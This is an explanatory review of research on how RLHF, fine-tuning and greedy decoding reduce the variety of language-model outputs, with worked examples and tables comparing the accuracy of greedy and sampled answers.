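The word "designed" in the title *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is a bit strong. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. A reference model that prefers one correct method by ten to one already fails that test, so the penalty is hardly the cause of the imbalance if training leaves it in place. When correct answers earn equal rewards, perfect training keeps all of the reference model's variety among them, though that may be much less variety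 than an even spread over all the good answers would give. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version ties the claim to common settings such as weak penalties and equal rewards, and with that limit the claim holds up.

Real training can make answers less varied than the optimum would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for either. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on "1", which the model had preferred from the start. According to the formula, the odds of "1" over "2" should have stayed the same, so any run that settled on "2" had moved away from the optimum. The feedback loop in Sinha and colleagues' equation is a plausible cause. When GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted the rewards to cancel the reference model's preferences among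 good answers, many runs kept a nearly even mix.

The choice of training algorithm also affects variety. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which a copy of the model is given a correct solution and then guides new attempts token by token. The copy favours attempts that resemble the solution it was given, and it is given common solutions more often. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, this method collapsed onto the region that the starting model slightly preferred, at every penalty strength. GRPO kept both regions with any positive penalty, which suggests that collapse is not inevitable.

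### Dividing the reward by popularity

Sinha and colleagues' remedy is inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of the answer that received it. Suppose 16 attempts at a problem produce answer X 8 times, answer Y 2 times and wrong answers 6 times, and each correct attempt starts with a reward of 1. X has a frequency of 0.5, so each X attempt receives 2. Y has a frequency of 0.125, so each Y attempt receives 8. Both answers receive 16 in total, so X no longer gets more reward for being more common. A minimum value for the frequency prevents very rare answers from receiving very large rewards.

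In the simplified setting, the new equation has a resting point where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward:

pᵢ = rᵢ / Σₖ rₖ

The method was tested on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, all known in advance. The score is the percentage of those valid answers that the trained model produces when sampled repeatedly. FlowRL is an earlier method that also aims for variety.

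| Method | Causal graphs | 3D block structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These improvements are big, but they depend heavily on the method's settings. The 43.9% score is the best result from fifteen combinations of group size and minimum frequency. With groups of 4 the score was 17.6%, barely above ordinary GRPO, and one combination with groups of 32 got 25.6%.

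The other main test was drug discovery, where the aim is to find many different molecules that score well. On a task called SYNTH, the number of molecules scoring above 0.85 rose from 418 with REINVENT, the standard method, to 1,580. On a harder task called ALL-AMIDE, the number scoring above 0.80 rose from 1 to 1,478. But REINVENT did far better in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, where it found 5,433 molecules at the same threshold on a task of the same name. Sinha and colleagues allowed only 5,000 evaluations, which explains part of the gap. Even so, GX-Chen and colleagues' baseline found its first hundred molecules in about 1,400 evaluations, while Sinha and colleagues' baseline hadn't found a hundred after 5,000. The two set-ups must differ in some other way, and the jump from 1 to 1,478 is probably due in large part to an unusually weak baseline.

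Inverse probability scaling also needs a program that can recognise when two responses give the same answer, which is easy for a number or a molecule but hard for an essay. Making probability proportional to reward can backfire, because a thousand poor answers with a reward of 0.01 each would together get as much probability as ten excellent ones with a reward of 1 each. The method also evens out only the final answers. In the grid experiment, the trained program still used just a few of the available paths to each place.

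### The text-davinci-002 episode

The idea that RLHF causes "mode collapse" spread partly because of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which hadn't been trained with RLHF. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, reported that when asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model kept replying that there was no single answer, often with more than 99% probability on each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it put much more probability on 97 than on any other number. The older base model davinci spread probability fairly evenly across the numbers, with slightly more on 42.

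janus tried raising the temperature. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into word salad. So the narrowing wasn't equivalent to a lower temperature, which a user could simply reverse. janus also edited the bugs answer partway through and let the model continue at temperature zero. It usually adapted to the edit for a sentence or so and then returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word.

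In the original title, janus blamed RLHF, but added a correction after several sources said OpenAI hadn't used it on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The observations were still valid, but they now suggested that supervised training was a cause.

OpenAI did use RLHF on the next model, text-davinci-003, which made it a better test. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 post also from Conjecture, compared it with text-davinci-002 and their shared base model. Text-davinci-003 no longer preferred 97, and across four random-number prompts the three models had no consistent ranking by next-token entropy. The post suggests that RLHF's KL penalty may explain this, since ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks one.

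Four prompts about random numbers are too little evidence for a general claim, and the post also mentions evidence against it, OpenAI's finding that RLHF made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated. A commenter raised a better objection, that next-token entropy doesn't always reflect the kind of sameness people complain about. An earlier model, trained to write text with positive sentiment, was notorious for ending its stories with a wedding party, even though its wording up to that point could be as unpredictable as any other model's. The same commenter found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than text-davinci-002's.

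### Which stage does the narrowing?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a more careful comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta base model, to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further against a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons, with β = 0.05. Before and after the reward stage, the model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. After the reward stage, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, though they contradicted each other about as often as before. GPT-4 also rated the later summaries higher.

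Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests a shared style. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the earlier model didn't have this effect. So the reward model's scoring can't fully explain the shared style, and something about the reinforcement learning must contribute.

Their early tests on general instructions, however, showed no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the measures suit short texts better than long ones. A stronger KL penalty made the summaries worse and less varied. In theory, it should have made them more varied, so the runs were probably some way from the optimum.

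In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) tested a series of models after each stage of training. They measured the spread of next-token probabilities separately from the differences between finished outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. This fits the objection about wedding parties, because a model can vary the wording of each sentence and still tell the same story every time.

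*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It tests the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints after every training stage. Each model generated 16 answers per prompt for prompts from 15 tasks, at temperature 0.6 with top-p sampling. The table shows how much the average difference in meaning between answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value. Think is the reasoning model, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

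| | Instruction tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think models, all of the net loss of variety came before reward training. Their instruction tuning used about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models, and a model that learns by imitation reproduces the limited variety of its examples. The Instruct models started from the narrowed Think checkpoint and then trained on examples from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Preference training then removed much of that gain.

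The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety because training hardly changed their behaviour. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they got 49% to 61% of greedy answers right, compared with 56% for the base model, and in creative writing they beat the base model only about half the time. Reinforcement learning can also greatly reduce variety on a particular task. On GSM8K, one stage of it lowered the Instruct model's diversity by 37% of the base model's level.

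Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct outputs. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from removing errors. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% remained, so the correct answers had also become more alike.

The answers lost variety in meaning more than in vocabulary. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though the trained models used more varied wording than the base model. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Switching off the Think models' written reasoning didn't restore the variety, and it cut accuracy on some tasks by about a third.

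### One attempt or many

If a model loses correct methods along with wrong ones, extra attempts should help it less. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test, while a trained model has a 90% chance on 70% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

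| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 28% | 99% |
| Trained model | 63% | 70% | 70% |

The trained model is far better for getting a single answer, but the base model is better when someone can generate 256 attempts and check them all. Real models show a milder version of this crossover. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models overtake models trained on correctness checks when the number of samples is large.

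Answers may start to become less varied before reward training. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) reports that pass@k falls quickly during supervised fine-tuning, even as pass@1 improves, and that later reinforcement learning does not restore pass@k. The paper attributes the fall to fine-tuning shifting probability towards a single line of reasoning and a single final answer.

A high pass@k doesn't always mean that a model can solve the problem, though. Random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. With hundreds of samples, even short numerical answers can be right by luck. A base model's lead at large k may therefore come partly from lucky guesses. Checking the working as well as the final answer would give a fairer comparison.

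The crossover also doesn't appear everywhere. Karouzos and colleagues found that every Olmo model, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts. The Think model solved 93% with a single greedy answer. On these problems, training made the model more dependable without reducing its coverage, as far as 16 attempts could show.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen3-1.7B to find routes through a graph, where several routes were correct but some were easier. With GRPO, pass@k rose steeply with more attempts. With self-distillation, the first attempt was good but further attempts added little. When the researchers cut some of the routes, the self-distilled model failed completely because it had learned only the easy ones. Further attempts also added little after self-distillation on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing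 is a bigger worry. The researchers didn't include the untrained model in these comparisons, so the results show that reward training can leave useful variety in place, but not how much it removed.

### Is some of the narrowing intended?

A base model is trained to predict text, and text written by many people contains many different answers. One reply to the text-davinci-002 report argued that an assistant should behave differently. If a user asks whether something is true and the model's probability is 80%, the assistant should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. A user who sees only one sampled "yes" or "no" can't tell that the model was uncertain.

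A standard scoring rule for forecasts supports this. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it's false), so lower is better. If the claim really does have an 80% chance of being true, the average penalties are:

| Policy | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Always say "80%" | 0.16 |
| Always say "certainly yes" | 0.20 |
| Say "certainly yes" 80% of the time and "certainly no" 20% | 0.32 |

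The best policy has no randomness, but neither does the policy in the second row, which always answers "yes", and a weaker model may well end up there. If the reward only checks whether a yes-or-no answer is correct, training pushes the model toward that policy, because always saying "yes" is right 80% of the time and mixing the two answers is right only 68% of the time. The output is then no more varied than if the model always said "probably", but it no longer includes any information about the uncertainty.

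This defence doesn't apply to every case. For example, a model that picks 97 whenever someone asks for a random number helps nobody. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) gives examples of both good and bad narrowing. Models write efficient code more often than would be expected from their training data, which is useful. They also write only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception, which misrepresents what readers thought.

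Predictable output also helps a model act as an agent, because an agent has to commit to one course and rely on its later steps fitting the earlier ones. A predictor does well by assigning probability to every plausible continuation. janus noticed this difference in 2022, writing that text-davinci-002 behaved more like a goal-directed agent than like the base model, which produced a different possible world with each sample.

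Suppose five copies of a model each write one part of a program, and there are two equally good formats for passing data between the parts. If each copy picks a format at random, all five agree on average only once in 16 attempts, whereas they always agree if the model always picks the same format. The case for predictability is strongest when, as here, the copies can't see each other's choices. Within a single response, the model can read what it has already written, so it could choose a different plan each time and still follow it consistently.

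## How much more variety does greedy decoding remove?

Greedy decoding removes all variety between runs of the same prompt, because every run produces the same tokens. How much it removes depends on how much variety remained after training. A trained model may give one answer such a high probability that greedy decoding changes almost nothing, but on other questions greedy decoding removes more variety than training did.

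### What training leaves behind

Random numbers are a convenient test because a perfect model would give every number the same probability. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked small open models for a random integer between 1 and 30. For the main results, Ansari added up the exact probability of each number instead of sampling answers, so the results describe the model before decoding. An even spread over 30 numbers has an entropy of 4.91 bits.

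The table shows some of Ansari's results as an effective number of choices (2 to the power of the entropy). The last two columns show how much of the total entropy loss comes from training and how much comes from greedy decoding.

| Model | Effective choices, base model | Effective choices, chat version | Bits lost in training | Bits lost to greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.3 | 24.4 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
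| OLMo-2-7B | 29.1 | 13.4 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 28.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

The chat version spread probability less evenly across numbers than the base model in all 15 pairs that Ansari could compare, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Gemma's chat version gives 17 a probability of 99.96%, so greedy decoding has almost no variety left to remove. OLMo-2's chat version also gives 17 the highest probability, but only 19%. Greedy decoding raises that to 100% because it always chooses the most probable number.

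The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the base models saw two worked examples and the chat models saw none. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, but larger models show a similar pattern. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit in 1,000 separate requests at each of three temperatures. It answered 7 about 40% of the time at temperature 1.5, about 70% at 0.7 and 100% at zero.

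### Counting the options in a longer response

For longer text, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, average the branching factor, or effective number of options per token, over a whole response:

B = exp(H(Y) / N)

H(Y) is the entropy of the complete response, calculated with natural logarithms, and N is the response's length in tokens. A model that always had four equally likely options for the next token would have a branching factor of 4.

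Yang and colleagues compared base and further-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks that included exam questions, news articles, stories and prompts made of random characters. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times higher than those of the further-trained models. At the start of a response they could be ten times higher, for example 12 compared with 1.2.

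In both kinds of model, the branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of some responses with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added more of its own text. So the fall seems to come mainly from the model building on what it has already written, while the later training lowers the starting level.

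In one series of models, the later training reduced the branching factor for story writing from 4.05 to 2.17, which is a drop from 2.02 to 1.12 bits per token. Training therefore removed 0.90 bits per token, and greedy decoding would remove the remaining 1.12.

Even a very low branching factor leaves many possible responses. At 1.2 options per token, a 100-token response effectively has 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, possible versions, though most of them probably differ only in wording.

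Yang and colleagues also argue that decoder settings hardly matter once the branching factor is low. As evidence, they report changes of under 10% for further-trained models and up to 31% for base models. These are relative falls in accuracy on science and maths questions, so they don't measure variety. The "under 10%" figure is also too low, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 20% of its accuracy between the best and worst settings, slightly more than the 19% lost by the much larger Llama-3-70B base model. The lowest temperature tested was 0.6, so the comparison doesn't include greedy decoding.

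### A slight preference becomes a certainty

Greedy decoding can change very few tokens and still change a lot of answers. Suppose a model writes a 100-token reply to a yes-or-no question. The first token is "yes" with probability 0.55 or "no" with probability 0.45, and at each of the other 99 steps the top token has a probability of 0.999. On average, sampling picks the top token 99.5% of the time, so by that measure it's almost identical to greedy decoding. But 45% of sampled replies start with "no", and none of the greedy ones do.

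Lowering the temperature has a surprisingly small effect on that first token until the temperature is very close to zero:

| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" | Entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 0.53 |
| Zero | 100% | 0% | 0 |

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% and "no" 45%, and a million users ask it the same question, sampling at temperature 1 gives about 550,000 of them a "yes" and 450,000 a "no". Greedy decoding gives all of them a "yes". If an update then lowers the probability of "yes" to 49%, the share of users who get a "yes" falls by about six percentage points under sampling and from 100% to zero under greedy decoding.

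The sampled split isn't necessarily better. A 55% probability doesn't mean that 55% of experts would say yes, and giving users contradictory advice at random has obvious problems. But if "yes" is wrong, greedy decoding gives everyone who asks the wrong answer.

On matters of opinion, trained models often give one answer much more than 55% of the time. Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between listed options, such as names for a baby boy or candidates for the most livable country. Even at temperature 0.7, the option it chose most often made up 89% of its answers on average. Greedy decoding would remove only the other 11%, but that would leave no variety in the answers to each question.

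### The same answer for everyone

Greedy decoding guarantees identical answers only for identical prompts. Two people who chat with an assistant rarely type exactly the same words, and their earlier messages differ too. But if an app sends a fixed prompt, such as "Suggest a name for the hero of a fantasy story", all its users in principle get the same name.

Different wording doesn't always add much variety, because models tend to return to the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 responses per model to each request at temperature 1. They converted the responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings, and scored the similarity of each pair, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in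 79% of cases.

Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." This match is less surprising because both models came from the same company, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which came from different companies, also shared several phrases in their advertising copy for a phone case.

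These similarity scores are less alarming than they sound. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

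Some of the effect remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Their best-known example, that metaphors about time fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", also partly holds up. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses from 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that 80.5% used a river and only 13.6% a weaver, alongside many rarer images. One idea dominated instead of two, which doesn't suggest more variety. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

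Nobody knows how this compares with people, because neither team has a usable set of human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of human writers might repeat themselves a good deal too.

Both teams sampled their responses, so greedy decoding did not cause the sameness they found. It would make each model's 50 responses identical. Different models could still give different answers, but they may also share a favourite. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), all six models tested preferred 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10. Ansari found the same favourite in 28 of 33 tests of chat models. Agreement was much weaker for numbers from 1 to 30, where 17 was the favourite in 14 of 33 tests.

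### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of people in surveys. They describe a person to the model (age, education, politics and so on), ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for a whole simulated population. The variety of the answers is part of the result, because a survey is supposed to show how people differ.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with GPT-4o and questions from American opinion surveys. They asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times at temperature 1. In 57% of cases all 50 answers were identical, so greedy decoding would probably make no difference there.

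They also looked at the scores behind such answers. When they told GPT-4o to choose between options at random with stated odds, the top option's raw score was sometimes 14 higher than the next one's, which makes it e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as probable. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

GPT-4o was much better at describing the spread of opinion than at reproducing it through its answers to the survey. When Jang and colleagues asked for the percentages directly, in a single call, the average error fell from 0.46 to 0.22. This error is the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey. A greedy answer can therefore contain information about variety if the model is asked for it.

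Two other studies found that temperature made little difference. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) generated full sets of answers with GPT, Gemini and Grok models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, and the spread hardly changed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested temperatures from 0 to 1.5. For two of the three models whose temperature could be changed, results varied no more across temperatures than across repeated runs at a single temperature.

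A likely explanation is that most of these models had little variety left for temperature to act on. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a linguistics study, the model gave nearly the same answers at temperatures from 0 to 2. The study notes that temperature can only add randomness to the distribution a model already has. The amount of variety left differs between models. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reports that, in word-association tests at temperature 1, a Qwen model gave fewer than five distinct answers to every cue word, while a Mistral model gave more than ten for three quarters of the cues. Greedy decoding would therefore remove far more variety from the Mistral model.

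Greedy decoding can also distort the average. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) notes that lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most probable answer, which can make predictions less accurate. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 35%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 10% to the answers 1 to 5, its sampled answers average 2.35, but its greedy answer is always 1.

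Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily make a simulated population unanimous, because the simulated people still differ from one another. Suppose 60 of 100 simulated people each have a 55% probability of saying yes, and the other 40 each have a 45% probability. Sampling gives 51 yeses on average. Greedy decoding gives exactly 60, since everyone in the larger group says yes and everyone in the smaller group says no. The population still looks divided, but if the model's probabilities are right, the result is nine points too high.

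In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), answers from simulated people with no description had an average entropy of 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for real people. Describing them with data from another questionnaire raised the average to 2.01 bits, much more than any change of temperature did.

Combining different models added little accuracy in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), because the models tended to make the same errors. The paper expresses the accuracy of simulated results as an equivalent number of real respondents. The best model was equivalent to 21.7 people, and all sixteen models together were equivalent to 22.7.

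### When does the loss matter?

If a question has one right answer, such as which digit is the only even prime, losing variety does no harm as long as the most probable answer is the right one. Vo and colleagues found that models almost always answered such easy questions correctly when sampled, so greedy decoding can remove only rare mistakes. Losing alternative wordings of a correct explanation is also harmless for most purposes.

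For writing and brainstorming, the harm from greedy decoding depends on who else is using the same prompt. One greedy response can list ten quite different ideas, which may satisfy a person who reads it once. But anyone who repeats the prompt gets the same ten ideas, which is a problem if they want a plot, a company name or a research idea that other people don't have.

Greedy decoding more directly limits the variety of synthetic data, which is examples that a model writes to train or test other models. Running one greedy prompt a thousand times gives a thousand copies of one example, so developers have to vary the prompt. Even then, small preferences can turn into large biases. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on random draws from 15 distributions, with one draw per request, and 10 of the models failed on all 15. The same weakness affected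 practical tasks. Models that wrote multiple-choice questions didn't spread the correct answers evenly across the positions, even when told to.

Greedy decoding could make this much worse. If a model puts the correct answer in position B with probability 0.28 and in each of the other three positions with probability 0.24, sampling favors B only slightly over a whole quiz. But greedy decoding always picks the most likely position, so if the model has the same preference on every question, every correct answer will be B.

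## Are greedy answers more accurate than sampled ones?

Greedy answers are often slightly more accurate than sampled ones when a question has a single right answer. In some 2024 tests of small models, the lead was large. In tests from 2025 and 2026, it was often only a point or two, and some reasoning models did much better when sampled.

These comparisons set one greedy answer against the average sampled answer. If a model solves a problem in 60 of 100 samples, its average sampled accuracy on that problem is 60%, which is also the chance that a user who asks once gets a right answer. Choosing the most common of the 100 answers would give a right answer, as would choosing the best one if someone could identify it, but both methods need many samples. Their accuracy can be much higher than the sampled average. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, mention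 an experiment in which Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, reached 97.7% on the GSM8K school maths problems when only the best of 256 attempts counted.

### How greedy decoding can help

Sampling occasionally picks an improbable token that makes no sense, and the model then has to continue from it. Suppose that at temperature 1, one bad token has a 0.1% probability at each step of a 300-token answer. Then 26% of sampled answers will contain it at least once, compared with 1.5% at temperature 0.7 and 77% at 1.3. Greedy decoding never picks the bad token, but in this example lowering the temperature to 0.7 already removes most of the risk.

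La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. More of their responses ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, but they didn't finish with more wrong answers. Some responses from Llama-3.1-8B started sensibly and ended in strings of unrelated words.

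At temperature 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B finished properly in 19 of 150 runs. It got 78.9% of those right, which matches its greedy score on the same questions. But 19 runs is thin evidence, and even the finished answers were less accurate than greedy ones for Hermes-3-8B (by 16 percentage points) and Mistral-7B (by 21).

Greedy decoding can also help when every option is plausible. If a model's probabilities match how often each answer is right, the most probable answer is usually right more often than a sampled one.

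### How it can hurt

The most probable first step may lead to a worse answer. Suppose a model can start a correct solution with "Let", "First" or "We", each with probability 0.2, and starts a wrong guess with "The", which has probability 0.4. Sampling is right 60% of the time, while greedy decoding is always wrong because it picks "The" when the probability of starting a correct solution is split among three words.

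*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 9.4% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, under greedy decoding. After 25 steps of reward training with GRPO, it solved 63.4%. Another method, which updated only about 40 tokens per step, reached 63.6%. Of the answers that method turned from wrong to right, 38% changed in the first tenth of the response, mostly because new opening tokens stopped the model from repeating the problem. The model could already solve many of these problems but started its answers badly.

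*Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, applies the same reasoning to factual errors. The model builds on an early mistake as it continues the answer, and a low temperature can reinforce false associations from training. This also happens in sampled answers, but the mistakes aren't the same in every sample.

### The 2024 comparisons

Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 samples on GPT-4-Turbo and six open models with 6 to 34 billion parameters. The table shows their scores, averaged across the models.

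| Benchmark | Greedy | Average sample | Models where greedy led |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 60.3 | 44.5 | 7 of 7 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult technical requests) | 32.7 | 28.9 | 6 of 7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.9 | 71.1 | 7 of 7 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 63.6 | 62.8 | 6 of 7 |
| MixEval (mostly short answers) | 76.5 | 75.8 | 5 of 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 26.5 | 26.9 | 1 of 7 |

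The samples used temperature 1 with no limit on improbable tokens, which is about the hardest ordinary setting for a small model. Sampling lowered the scores of GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model, by only 0.7 points on GSM8K and 5.5 on HumanEval, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's HumanEval score by 26.7 points.

Song and colleagues also highlight a GSM8K question that Qwen2-7B answered correctly under greedy decoding but got wrong in 89% of 128 samples. Manny pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the classes he attends end up costing more than $10 each. He can miss four, because six classes at $10 each cost $60. The greedy response calculated that ten classes cost $6 each, then reached the right number by luck when it subtracted 6 dollars from 10 classes.

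Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, tested fourteen decoders on the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. Eight were deterministic, including greedy decoding and beam search, and six used sampling. On the MBPP programming problems, the base model scored from 7.8% to 21.2% depending on the decoder. The chat model's scores varied less, from 16.0% to 21.6%.

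A likely reason is that the chat model's probabilities were more concentrated. Its average next-token entropy on maths problems was 0.27, compared with 1.05 for the base model, so different decoding methods were more likely to choose the same tokens. The chat model's output was also less repetitive.

For the chat model, sampling with an adjusted temperature even beat greedy decoding, by 20.0% to 17.2% on MBPP and 25.5% to 24.8% on GSM8K. But Shi and colleagues tried nine temperatures and reported the best score for each dataset, while greedy decoding, which has no temperature to adjust, had only one score. If all nine temperatures were equally good and their scores varied independently, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level.

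### Multiple choice

La Rosa gives full greedy scores for ten of the thirteen models. All of them reasoned briefly in writing before choosing an option. Their average accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 54.4% with greedy decoding, 51.8% at temperature 0.7 and 50.8% at temperature 1. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Greedy | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 47.8% | 39.7% |
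| Hermes-3-8B | 52.0% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0% | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 62.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.0% | 63.7% | 66.7% |

Greedy decoding is clearly more accurate than sampling on Llama-3.1-8B, no more accurate than sampling at temperature 0.7 on Qwen3-8B, and less accurate than sampling on Gemma-3-12B. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model, but Hermes-3 lost half as much accuracy when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, so the training after the base model affects how much accuracy a model loses at higher temperatures.

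Each score is based on the same 50 business questions. Hermes-3's greedy score comes from a single run, in which it answered 26 correctly. In an earlier run of the same test at temperature 0.7, it scored 46.7% instead of 42.7%, so its greedy lead could easily be half as large. The models have at most 12 billion parameters, and La Rosa switched off their long reasoning mode. Tests like this rely heavily on open models partly because, as *VeriInteresting* (2026) notes, some commercial services don't let users control the decoder.

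*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports higher accuracy with greedy decoding than with sampling, and proves a theorem about when greedy decoding is optimal for questions with a fixed set of answers. Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small model that handles images and text, scored 73.2% on the MMLU exam questions with greedy decoding, and between 68.8% and 71.8% with two sampling methods that discard improbable tokens. Greedy decoding also beat top-p sampling for all four models tested on POPE, which measures whether models report objects that aren't in a picture. The largest gap was 16.2 points of accuracy, on MiniGPT-4, a model from 2023.

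### Factual errors

People often set the temperature to zero in the hope of getting fewer invented facts. Shi and colleagues concluded that deterministic decoders tend to hallucinate less, based on FActScore, which splits a text into small factual claims and measures the share that are true. With the chat model, beam search scored highest, at 47.8%, but greedy decoding scored 44.7%, lower than four of the six sampling methods, so the result supports using beam search rather than setting the temperature to zero. The eight deterministic decoders and the six sampling methods both averaged 45.2%, although one deterministic decoder that often failed to stop writing lowered the deterministic average.

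*MemoReason* (2026) tested whether models answer correctly from documents. OLMo-3-7B got 69.7% of questions about real facts right at temperature zero and 69.4% at 0.5. On questions about invented facts, which the model couldn't have memorised, it scored 66.5% at zero and 66.0% at 0.5.

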